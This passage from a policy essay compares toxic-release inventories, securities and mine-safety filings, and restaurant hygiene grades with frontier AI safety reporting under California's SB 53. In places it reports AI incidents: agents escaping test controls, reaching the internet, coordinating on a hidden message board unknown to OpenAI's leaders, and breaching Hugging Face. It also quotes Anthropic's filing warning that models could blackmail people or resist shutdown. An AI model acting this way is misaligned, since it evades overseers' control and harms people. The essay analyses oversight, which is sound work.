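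A government can also lose information when it tries to reduce companies' paperwork. Plants that meet certain conditions can file a short certificate, Form A, instead of the detailed Form R. In December 2006 EPA let more plants use the short form. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about the effect on the public in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

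Plants that should report but don't are probably a smaller problem. Minnesota officials searched for them and found many, but these tended to be minor polluters, and adding them hardly changed the totals.

### Neighbours and house prices

Congress wrote the law for people who live near the plants, and some of them used the data. EPA's *How Are the Toxics Release Inventory Data Used?* (2003) describes how two environmental groups in Richmond, California, used the inventory and other databases to identify the area's 20 largest industrial polluters. The groups ranked Chevron's oil refinery first and used their report to open talks. In Wisconsin, an environmental board used the data to show that pulp and paper mills were the state's largest industrial source of toxic releases, although the industry claimed its earlier cuts had made further improvement unnecessary.

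Examples like these show what the data made possible but not how often it happened. House prices give a broader test, because if neighbours learn that a plant is dirtier than they thought, homes near it should lose value. Bui and Mayer studied Massachusetts, using price indexes built from repeated sales of the same homes to avoid simply comparing industrial districts with pleasant suburbs. The first publication of the inventory had virtually no effect on prices. Later cuts in releases had no significant effect either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5% even from large cuts. The results were no different in places where people read more newspapers.

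Bui and Mayer tested whether neighbours had anticipated the toxic release figures by checking whether house prices moved before publication, but found no such movement. The size of the cuts in releases was also unrelated to the local political factors that would help a community organise against a polluter. Bui and Mayer doubt that the public could make much sense of such complex data.

Sanders (2012) reached a different result with later data. When EPA extended the inventory to several heavily polluting industries in the late 1990s, house prices in the affected areas fell by 2–3%. The new figures became public in 2000, according to a later version of the study by Moulton, Sanders and Wentland that uses individual home sales. By then the data were much easier to use. In 1998 the group Environmental Defense had launched Scorecard, a website that let people look up polluters by postcode, and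 it received 500,000 requests on its first day. Better access might explain why buyers reacted in 2000 but not in 1989, although the new industries were also different and some were much dirtier.

### A cleaner test from drinking water

Another American disclosure law avoids the inventory's worst problem. In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on the contaminants in their water and any violations of drinking water standards. Suppliers already had to meet those standards, so there were records of violations from before the reports began. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while states could let those serving fewer than 10,000 people use less direct methods, such as printing it in a newspaper.

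Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. This let them compare the larger suppliers' violations before and after the mailings began, and compare any change with that at suppliers that did not have to mail. The law led the larger suppliers to reduce their violations.

This comparison is much more convincing than a falling national total, though it is not a randomised trial. Large suppliers have more money and staff, and another change in those years might have helped them more than small ones. Suppliers also collect most of the water samples themselves, so the results could look somewhat better even if the water did not improve.

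Most households cannot switch to another water supplier, so lost sales are unlikely to explain the improvement. Complaints and embarrassment seem more likely. A reported violation was also easy to understand, because it meant that the supplier had broken a standard, while a householder who reads that a factory released 4,000 pounds of toluene has no obvious way to tell whether that is bad.

### What carries over to frontier AI

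Like a chemical plant, a frontier developer writes its own report and chooses many of the methods behind it. Estimates of how likely a model is to evade its monitors are far rougher than estimates of how much solvent a plant has lost. In both cases, a change of method can look like progress. If a developer replaces a hard test with an easier one, the reported danger falls even though the model hasn't changed.

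Large companies account for most of the problem in both toxic releases and frontier AI. Publicly held companies produced nearly three-quarters of the releases in Hamilton's data. Frontier AI is far more concentrated, which makes verification easier. EPA could survey only a tiny fraction of its reporting plants, but an AI regulator with a competent staff could examine every large developer's report. The regulator would need access to the developers, because AI has no equivalent of an air monitor outside a plant's fence. Hugging Face's detection system served as one by accident in July 2026, but it could not have shown what the agents were doing inside OpenAI.

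AI developers can also move a problem outside the scope of the report, as chemical companies did when they sent waste off site. A developer with a worrying model could avoid the public report that SB 53 requires at release by keeping the model for its own use. Investors, journalists and other developers would then see nothing, because developers send their summaries on internal use only to the state.

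If Bui is right that much of the toxics data's effect came from officials using it, then AI reports will have more effect when their recipient has the power to act. American officials could use the inventory to strengthen pollution laws they were already enforcing. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable limits on AI models to enforce.

AI has no common unit like the pound. Pounds are a crude measure, but they let anyone rank factories and track each one's changes over time. The nearest equivalent in AI is a count of incidents, which is even cruder. Anthropic's unintended visa applications and the breach of Hugging Face would each count as one incident. A company judged by its total would have an incentive to eliminate the harmless incidents first, and perhaps to stop looking for the rest. A better model may be the one used for drinking water, which is to report whether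 a company met a standard. No government has set such a standard for frontier models, but developers have set some for themselves in the frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish. If developers had to report every violation of those standards, their reports would be easier to judge than a count of incidents.

Publishing everything also carries a greater risk of revealing information that competitors or attackers could use. A company official told Cohen that he had tried to reconstruct his own firm's production process from public environmental filings and had come within a few percentage points. After the September 2001 attacks, EPA took plans describing worst-case chemical accidents off its website for fear that terrorists would use them. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of how its agents broke out of a test, could similarly help an attacker. This is a reason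 to send some safety information only to regulators, even though doing so gives up the public pressure the inventory was supposed to create.

The hardest part of toxic release inventories to reproduce for frontier AI is the local readership. People who live near a factory know that they breathe its air, and they have newspapers to tell them about its emissions. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, looked at 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more press coverage of their emissions. Frontier models have no equivalent local public. For example, before July 2026, Hugging Face had no more reason than thousands of other companies to study OpenAI's safety reports.

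## Securities disclosure

Many people are paid to read what companies that sell shares to the public disclose, but AI safety reports have no such readership. American securities law has required companies to report to investors since the 1930s. Congress wrote it to protect people who buy shares, but in 2010 it also used the law to make mining companies report on worker safety. In October 2026, Anthropic had to describe the dangers of its models to sell shares.

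### How the law makes companies tell the truth

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing its business, finances and risks. It then files regular reports, plus a shorter report, Form 8-K, when certain events occur. The SEC does not vouch for these filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

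An independent auditor checks a company's financial statements. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but a separate body inspects auditors' work. The description of risks is outside the audit, and auditors read it only for conflicts with those statements. A statement about AI safety in an annual report therefore gets little more outside checking than one in a quarterly summary to California.

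Liability, however, covers the whole document. The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the regular reports. Investors who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it should have included, and they do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

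These lawsuits can be expensive. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its risks had not materially changed, although it had found a flaw that exposed data from users of its social network, Google+. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million, which is 350 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

SEC staff read companies' filings and write to the companies with questions, so the agency uses requests to improve reports that companies must file even when it hasn't asked for them.

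| | US securities law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing reports | Registration statement, regular reports, reports of certain events | Framework, release reports, quarterly summaries, incident reports |
| Required outside check | Audit of the financial statements | None |
| Who can sue over a false report | The SEC, investors and, for crimes, federal prosecutors | The attorney general |
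| Follow-up questions | Routine, from SEC staff | No power in the act for the office that receives the reports |

### Did investors gain?

Economists argued for decades about whether these disclosure rules helped investors. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared new shares sold in the 1920s, before the law, with new shares sold around 1950, tracking each share's price against the market for up to five years. Buyers did worse than the market in both periods, and Stigler concluded that regulation had done little for them on average. Results varied less in the later period, but he thought this was because the law had kept riskier companies from selling shares. Friend and Herman replied the same year that his data contained errors and that the corrected figures favoured the SEC.

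Stigler's comparison has the same weakness as the national totals for toxic releases. A depression and a world war separated his two groups, so many things besides the law had changed.

Benston (1973) used a better comparison in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made companies on the New York Stock Exchange publish their sales figures, which many already did. If the new information had been valuable, the shares of the companies that had kept their sales private should have behaved differently once the law applied. Benston found no such effect. But both groups came under the act's other rules, including its penalties for lying, at the same time, so he could test only whether publishing sales figures had helped, not whether the law as a whole had.

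The best evidence on this question comes from a gap in the original law, which required only companies listed on an exchange to report. In 1964, Congress extended the rules to larger companies whose shares dealers traded directly with one another, or "over the counter". Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with similar listed ones for which nothing had changed.

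From when the change was first proposed until it took effect, the shares of the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than those of the listed companies. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. The second result is more convincing because companies complied at different times, which makes it less likely that other news explains the gains.

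These gains are large, but their source is unclear. Some may have come from managers, who could no longer exploit what other shareholders did not know. The amendments also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so disclosure cannot explain all of the gains. A higher share price shows only that shareholders were better off. An AI developer's shareholders might similarly gain from learning more about its business while the people its models could harm gained nothing.

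### Companies that left the market

In 1999 a new rule required every company on the OTC Bulletin Board, a quotation system for small companies, to file reports with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost forced smaller companies off the board. Their shares could still trade in the Pink Sheets, which did not require the companies to register. Shares of companies that stayed and started filing became easier to trade, as one would expect if buyers felt better informed.

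Companies that had already been filing also saw their share prices rise, and their shares became permanently easier to trade, even though their own duties had not changed. Bushee and Leuz see this as a sign that one company's disclosure benefits others. An honest company may look more trustworthy once other companies in its market have to meet the same standard.

A more recent rule had similar results. From September 2021, dealers could publish prices for an over-the-counter share only if the company made current information public. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had not been publishing this information. About 800 companies began to disclose before the deadline, and the rest lost their public quotes. Dealers had quoted both a buying and a selling price for about 90% of the securities that lost public quotes, but afterward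 did so for under 15%.

The share prices of companies that signalled they would comply rose by an average of 19.5% relative to the market within three days. Even companies with no revenue or growing losses gained. Investors may have been rewarding openness, but they were also learning that they would still be able to sell their shares, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Most companies stayed silent despite the cost, contrary to the simple theory of unravelling.

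The cost of writing reports should be a much smaller concern for frontier developers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, so even a safety report that cost $10 million to write would use less than a thousandth of it. But a developer can still avoid a reporting system, for example by staying private or keeping a model for internal use.

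### Mine safety records

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by a listed company, Massey Energy. That summer Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly in response to the financial crisis, and included a section on mine safety. Posner (2011), in *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Mining Safety Disclosure Required Under Dodd-Frank*, explains that companies operating mines in the United States must include safety information for each mine, such as serious violations, proposed fines and deaths, in their regular reports to the SEC. They must also file a Form 8-K after an imminent danger order, which a government inspector issues when miners have to leave part of a mine at once.

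Investors could already find these records on the website of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines. Because the new rule changed where the information appeared but added almost nothing to it, researchers could test whether the location matters.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Inspectors visited both groups and their agency published the records, but only the first group also had to include them in financial reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injuries fell from 100 to 80 at the first group and from 100 to 92 at the second. Without the reporting requirement, injuries at the first group would have fallen to 92, as they did at the second, so the requirement reduced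 them by 13%, from 92 to 80.

Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that, at mines belonging to the study's 151 SEC-registered owners, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to other mines. The hourly rate matters because a mine that inspectors visit less will get fewer citations even if it is no safer.

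Citations from inspectors fell along with reported injuries. This matters because mine operators report injuries themselves, and a company under pressure from investors might have hidden some. Mine productivity also fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. That makes sense if miners were spending more time on precautions, whereas a company that only hid injuries would have had no reason to produce less.

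The study makes a strong case, but companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The main doubt is whether the groups would have changed in the same way without the filing requirement. The Upper Big Branch disaster happened at a listed company, and the deaths and publicity may have made other listed companies more careful even without the requirement.

### Who reads, and where

Christensen and colleagues think the filings worked by making investors more aware of safety. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted particularly strongly. The median share price reaction to a safety citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also reported it in an 8-K.

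An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that disclosing an imminent danger order reduced a company's value by an average of 0.39%. At that rate, a company worth $1 billion would lose $3.9 million, far more than the usual fine for a safety violation. Bui's objection to studies that rely on a single day's share prices is much weaker here because companies made these disclosures on many different dates.

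Even for professional investors, who presumably knew how to use a government website, checking it for every mine every day is tedious, and the records are hard to interpret. Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings, by contrast, "effectively the billboards of the financial community".

The filings may also have informed the companies' own executives. Executives who must certify a report have a reason to ask what is in it, and safety managers whose figures go into it have a reason to tell them about problems early. The share price evidence cannot rule out this effect. It would matter a great deal for AI, because the OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July 2026 outage did not know about the agents' message board. An executive who had to sign a statement about agents escaping their controls might have asked what the agents were doing.

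Frontier developers now publish their safety frameworks on their websites and send quarterly summaries to a state emergency office. Few investors are likely to look in either place. Repeating the main facts in a financial report would cost little, and the experience of mining companies suggests that it could change how developers behave even if it revealed nothing new.

Disclosing AI safety information in securities filings would work only if the facts were as good as those in mining companies' reports. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and record what they find. A mining company can't avoid a citation by choosing not to look for hazards, and it has little room to describe the citation favorably. No inspector writes citations for AI models, so a developer would be describing its own tests in filings where it has the most reason to reassure investors.

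The benefits for miners as a whole are also less certain than the results for listed companies. In *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Christensen himself notes that listed companies might respond by giving up their most dangerous mines to private owners who file nothing. The figures for listed companies would then look better, but the miners would be no safer. He also doubts that the SEC, whose expertise is in finance, is the right agency to enforce rules about social problems.

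*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that private owners are worse for safety. Gilje and Wittry found that safety in American coal mines deteriorated dramatically under the ownership of listed companies, mostly at the mines where productivity rose the most. They suggest that shareholders could not see managers' actions, and that private owners had closer ties to the places where they mined. This is consistent with the mine disclosure study. If managers of listed companies neglect safety because shareholders can't see it, disclosing safety information to shareholders should help.

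### Annual reports full of boilerplate

Mining companies had to report facts that somebody else had documented. Most of an annual report is prose that the company writes about itself, and this kind of disclosure has a worse record.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used software to sort the text of American annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The reports roughly doubled in length. They also became more repetitive, harder to read and less specific, and companies copied more of the text from one year to the next. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standards body explained most of the growth, and three topics accounted for nearly all of it: the valuation of assets, internal controls and risk factors.

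The risk factors section is the part of a company's securities filings most like an AI safety report, because it describes what could go wrong. Lawyers have good reason to make it long, since a company may be sued if it leaves out a danger that comes about, but nobody sues over an unnecessary warning. A 1995 law gives them another reason by protecting many forecasts from lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings.

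Even so, the risk factor section of a corporate filing does carry information. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and wrote most about the kinds of risk they faced. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how specific the text was by counting names, places, dates and amounts, and found that investors reacted more strongly to more specific risk factors. Similarly, readers would learn more from a developer's statement that its agents reached the internet during four tests in May than from three pages of warnings about "unexpected model behaviour".

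More worryingly, investors seem to overlook important changes in company reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones, using filings from 1995 to 2014. Most companies reuse last year's text, and when one rewrites a passage, the reason is usually bad news. Buying shares in companies whose reports changed little and betting against those whose reports changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

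Prices did not move when the reports came out, but did over the following months, as investors learned the bad news in other ways. The companies had disclosed the information, and anyone could have found it by comparing two public documents, but most investors apparently did not.

A regulator could make successive reports easier to compare by requiring developers to mark what has changed since the last one. SB 53 requires large developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but not to their quarterly summaries. If a developer quietly dropped a sentence about monitoring all its internal agents from its summary, an official would notice only by remembering it.

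### Questions from the SEC

The SEC responds to vague reports with comment letters. By law, its staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If something is unclear or seems to be missing, they ask the company in writing to explain it or to say more in future filings. The company replies, often after its lawyers have debated the wording, and the exchange continues until the staff have no more questions. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies.

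Comment letters are requests for information, like the subpoenas that OpenAI received in 2026, but SEC staff do not need to suspect wrongdoing to send one, because they routinely review filings. They have already read the company's report, so they can ask about a particular paragraph instead of demanding all documents on a subject. The letter itself carries no penalty. The SEC has the most leverage when a company is about to sell shares, because the sale cannot go ahead until the registration statement takes effect.

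A regulator that can question only some companies would like the others to learn from the answers. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) tested whether they do. Companies that had received no comment letter changed their risk factor disclosures more the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

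Some of these changes might have happened anyway. If a new danger emerges in an industry, the SEC may ask the leading company about it while the others are already rewriting their warnings. Changing more of the wording also doesn't necessarily improve a disclosure, since a company can add a page of boilerplate. But a simple explanation fits the pattern. Companies' lawyers may read the SEC's letters to competitors and fix the same problem in their own filings before the SEC writes to them.

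For AI, the effect would depend on whether regulators published their requests. The European Commission does not seem to have published its August 2026 requests to AI developers, so a company that received none can't learn much from them. Alabama published its subpoena, but other developers could learn from it only what to expect after a disaster. A published letter asking one developer why its framework defined no threshold for loss of control would show every other developer what the regulator expected. With so few frontier developers, though, a regulator could write to all of them. Publication would then be more useful for showing outsiders which questions a company had struggled to answer.

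### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public. For the first time, a leading AI company could be sued under the strict rules for share offerings over how it described its dangers to investors.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as the one in Meta's filing.

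Some of the warnings are unusual for a document meant to sell shares. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown, according to a summary from The Register that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. Ortutay quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

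Mowshowitz and Chakravorti both criticized how Anthropic's IPO filing described AI's risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. He calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that count deserve attention. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company said little about the risks to people other than investors. He proposes a second prospectus, written for the public.

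His complaint is really about securities law, which requires a company to describe what could hurt its investors. Suppose an agent damaged other people's computers and the developer paid $20 million to settle. That would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, and the company's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors did not need to know. The same incident would matter even less to shareholders of a company as large as Alphabet. Congress avoided this problem for mines by requiring companies to report every serious violation, whether or not it was material. Woody reports the objection that such rules stretch the idea of materiality. But without such a rule, an AI developer's financial reports will mention only the incidents that threaten its profits.

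The Alphabet case shows that a company may mislead investors if it says a danger "could" occur when it already has. Anthropic had disclosed its models' unintended visa applications and false police tip earlier in October, so it is less open to that accusation than a company that had kept such incidents quiet. In this way, liability encourages candour, at least in a company that is about to sell shares.

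Anthropic amended the filing a week later, and Rijo notes that the new version contained additional text on AI safety. The SEC's staff may have asked for it, or Anthropic may have added it voluntarily. The comment letters should show which once the SEC publishes them.

Shareholders probably could not press Anthropic on safety as they seem to have pressed mining companies. After the sale, a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic will elect most of the board. Investors who disliked what they read could still sell their shares. That would hurt Anthropic, which, according to Rijo, has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power and may need to raise more money.

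Anthropic also warned its investors about the risk of a safety incident involving any frontier AI, including models it did not build. Its shareholders therefore have a stake in what happens at its competitors, but they cannot learn about that from Anthropic's filings.

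## Restaurant hygiene grades

Diners in many American cities can judge a restaurant's hygiene from one letter in its window, whereas Anthropic's investors had to look for the dangers of AI in a 335-page filing. One study from Los Angeles is the main reason hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure that works, and researchers have since argued over whether that study was right.

Under the system that Los Angeles County introduced in January 1998, a restaurant starts each inspection with 100 points. The inspector deducts a set number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its score instead of a letter. Where display is compulsory, the restaurant must hang its card where customers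 can see it.

The regulator produces hygiene grades through its own inspections. Restaurants don't report information, either unprompted or on request, so the system depends on inspectors scoring honestly and consistently.

### The Los Angeles study

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted for grade cards a month later. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used this sudden change to test whether information for customers makes companies improve. They collected every inspection result from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999.

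Scores rose sharply, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. After accounting for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised the average score by 4.4 points, or about 5%. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Compulsory cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and reduced it by 1% at those with a C.

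Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie examined hospital records. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model that also included digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a comparison, they estimated that the grade cards reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

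Nearly 30 jurisdictions, including New York City and South Korea, adopted grading after the study came out, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). In 61% of the local debates identified in the 2019 paper, someone cited the fall in illness as a reason to adopt grading.

### Why the health effect did not survive

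Ho and colleagues obtained hospital records going back to 1983 and found another explanation. Southern California had experienced one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and had little effect in the north. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995, after the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with all the rest of California, so the end of a regional outbreak looked like an improvement specific to Los Angeles.

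Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, shows the problem clearly.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades that year. The model estimated an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles, though none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

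The model also wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when food-related admissions were falling and the others were rising. Ho and colleagues show the problem by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is roughly 10%, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. Admissions changed almost equally in both places, so the grades had made no visible difference.

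The faulty model replaced the two trends outside Los Angeles with their average, a fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, food-related admissions in Los Angeles seemed to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and other digestive admissions to have risen by an extra 0.14. The model added these two differences and attributed a fall of nearly 0.3 to the grades.

When Ho and colleagues corrected this fault but still compared Los Angeles with all of California, as the original study had, the estimated effect of compulsory cards fell from 0.31 to 0.20 and remained statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they also used Southern California as the comparison, or when they also counted campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out. The choice of comparison therefore mattered at least as much as the fault in the model.

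In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that there was a decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have made restaurants across the region cleaner. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. But the apparent effect was equally large everywhere within the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the restaurants, so the outbreak is a much better explanation.

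In 2005 Jin and Leslie published a second analysis with several public health specialists, using admissions from 1993 to 2000. It found a 13% fall that lasted three years. These data included the outbreak's peak, but the study still compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, much of which had no outbreak to recover from, so Ho and colleagues' criticism applies almost as strongly.

They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers paid attention still stands. There is also some evidence that kitchens really improved. Jin and Leslie found that violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%, and an inspector can't easily overlook these because the next inspector will see them. But nobody has shown convincingly that the grades reduced illness in Los Angeles.

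### New York and Seattle

New York City introduced letter grades for restaurants in July 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared the city's salmonella infections with those in the rest of New York State from 1994 to 2015. After grading began, the city's infection rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state.

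This study is less vulnerable than the one in Los Angeles. It covers 16 years before the letter grades, and its model lets the city and the rest of the state follow different trends. But it may have the same problem with its comparison group. Firestone and Hedberg found that infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties, which had no letter grades. They suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in Manhattan, but something else affecting the whole metropolitan area would produce the same pattern. The city had also changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines and offered more training, so even a real fall might have had little to do with the letters.

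In a survey of health departments, those using some form of grading reported 61% fewer outbreaks on average, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*. This is weak evidence that grading reduced outbreaks, because departments that choose to grade may differ in many other ways, including how hard they look for outbreaks.

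The strongest evidence comes from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. When the county introduced hygiene ratings in 2017, it phased them in by region, in random order, over four quarters. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) could therefore compare regions that already had ratings with regions that did not yet have them. It found no significant change in illness or hospital admissions. The largest fall in reported illness consistent with the data was 7%, well below the famous 20% figure from Los Angeles.

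The county also hired outside inspectors to watch how restaurants handled food. These inspectors gave no ratings and sent the restaurants no reports, so they had no reason to be lenient. They saw no significant improvement. Meanwhile, the county's regular inspectors recorded far fewer of the serious violations that count towards a rating, while minor violations, which don't count, stayed at about the same level. The ratings apparently changed how the regular inspectors recorded violations more than how restaurants handled food.

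A trial in one county over little more than a year can't settle the matter for every grading system. King County uses four descriptions, from "Excellent" to "Needs to improve", instead of letters, and some benefits may take longer to appear. But this is the only randomised trial of hygiene grading, and its results aren't confounded by the coincidental end of a regional outbreak.

### Scores just above the line

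Before Los Angeles introduced its grade cards, restaurants' scores formed a smooth curve. Afterwards the curve had a tall spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think it far more plausible that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that managers aimed for exactly 90. Some managers may have done so, since a higher score brings no better card, but few could control an inspection that precisely.

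Scores in San Diego also cluster at 90. Handan-Nader and colleagues quote an inspector there who said of an 89 in 1980, "I usually warn somebody at that point. It's a judgment call." This can happen without bribery, because an inspector who gives a B has to explain it to an owner who is about to lose customers, and overlooking one violation avoids the argument.

Such leniency makes the grades less informative even for restaurants that did not benefit from it. Suppose five restaurants deserve scores of 98, 94, 89, 86 and 82. With honest grading, two get an A and three get a B. If the inspector raises the 89 to a 90, the average true score falls from 96 to about 94 among the As, and from about 86 to 84 among the Bs. The city can now report that 60% of its restaurants have an A instead of 40%, although no kitchen is cleaner. Customers who choose a restaurant with either grade will, on average,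 get a slightly dirtier kitchen than before.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that grade inflation was most extreme in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant had an A. New York's scores varied widely, but they depended so much on the inspector that a good score was a poor guide to how clean the restaurant would be later. Grading also diverted inspectors' time from serious hazards to disputes over grades.

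King County tried to avoid both problems. It bases ratings on a restaurant's last four inspections and adjusts for how strict inspectors are in each area. It also sent randomly chosen pairs of inspectors to score the same kitchens independently and compare results, which made scores more accurate and consistent. Inspectors still recorded fewer serious violations once ratings began, and they can agree with one another even if they have all become too lenient. The county also resets its thresholds each year, which helps more because it keeps general leniency from giving every restaurant the top rating.

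### Compulsory and voluntary display

If customers assumed the worst about a restaurant with no grade in its window, as in Grossman's apple example, governments would not need to make display compulsory. England and Wales rate food businesses from 0 to 5 under the same scheme and publish the ratings online. Wales has required businesses to display their rating at the entrance since November 2013, while display is voluntary in England.

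Display is much more common in Wales than in England, where businesses with a 5 are more likely to put up the sticker than businesses with a low rating. English customers could look up a missing rating on their phones or assume it is bad, but enough do neither that businesses still benefit from hiding a poor rating. Comparing the two countries is less useful for judging whether compulsory display makes food safer, because ratings have improved in both.

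Display was also voluntary at first in some cities within Los Angeles County. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, not far short of the 4.4 points under compulsory display, but Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon. Voluntary and compulsory display differed more in their effects on revenue. Under voluntary display, restaurants with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A, perhaps because customers assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. Dye makes a similar argument about managers who may or may not have news.

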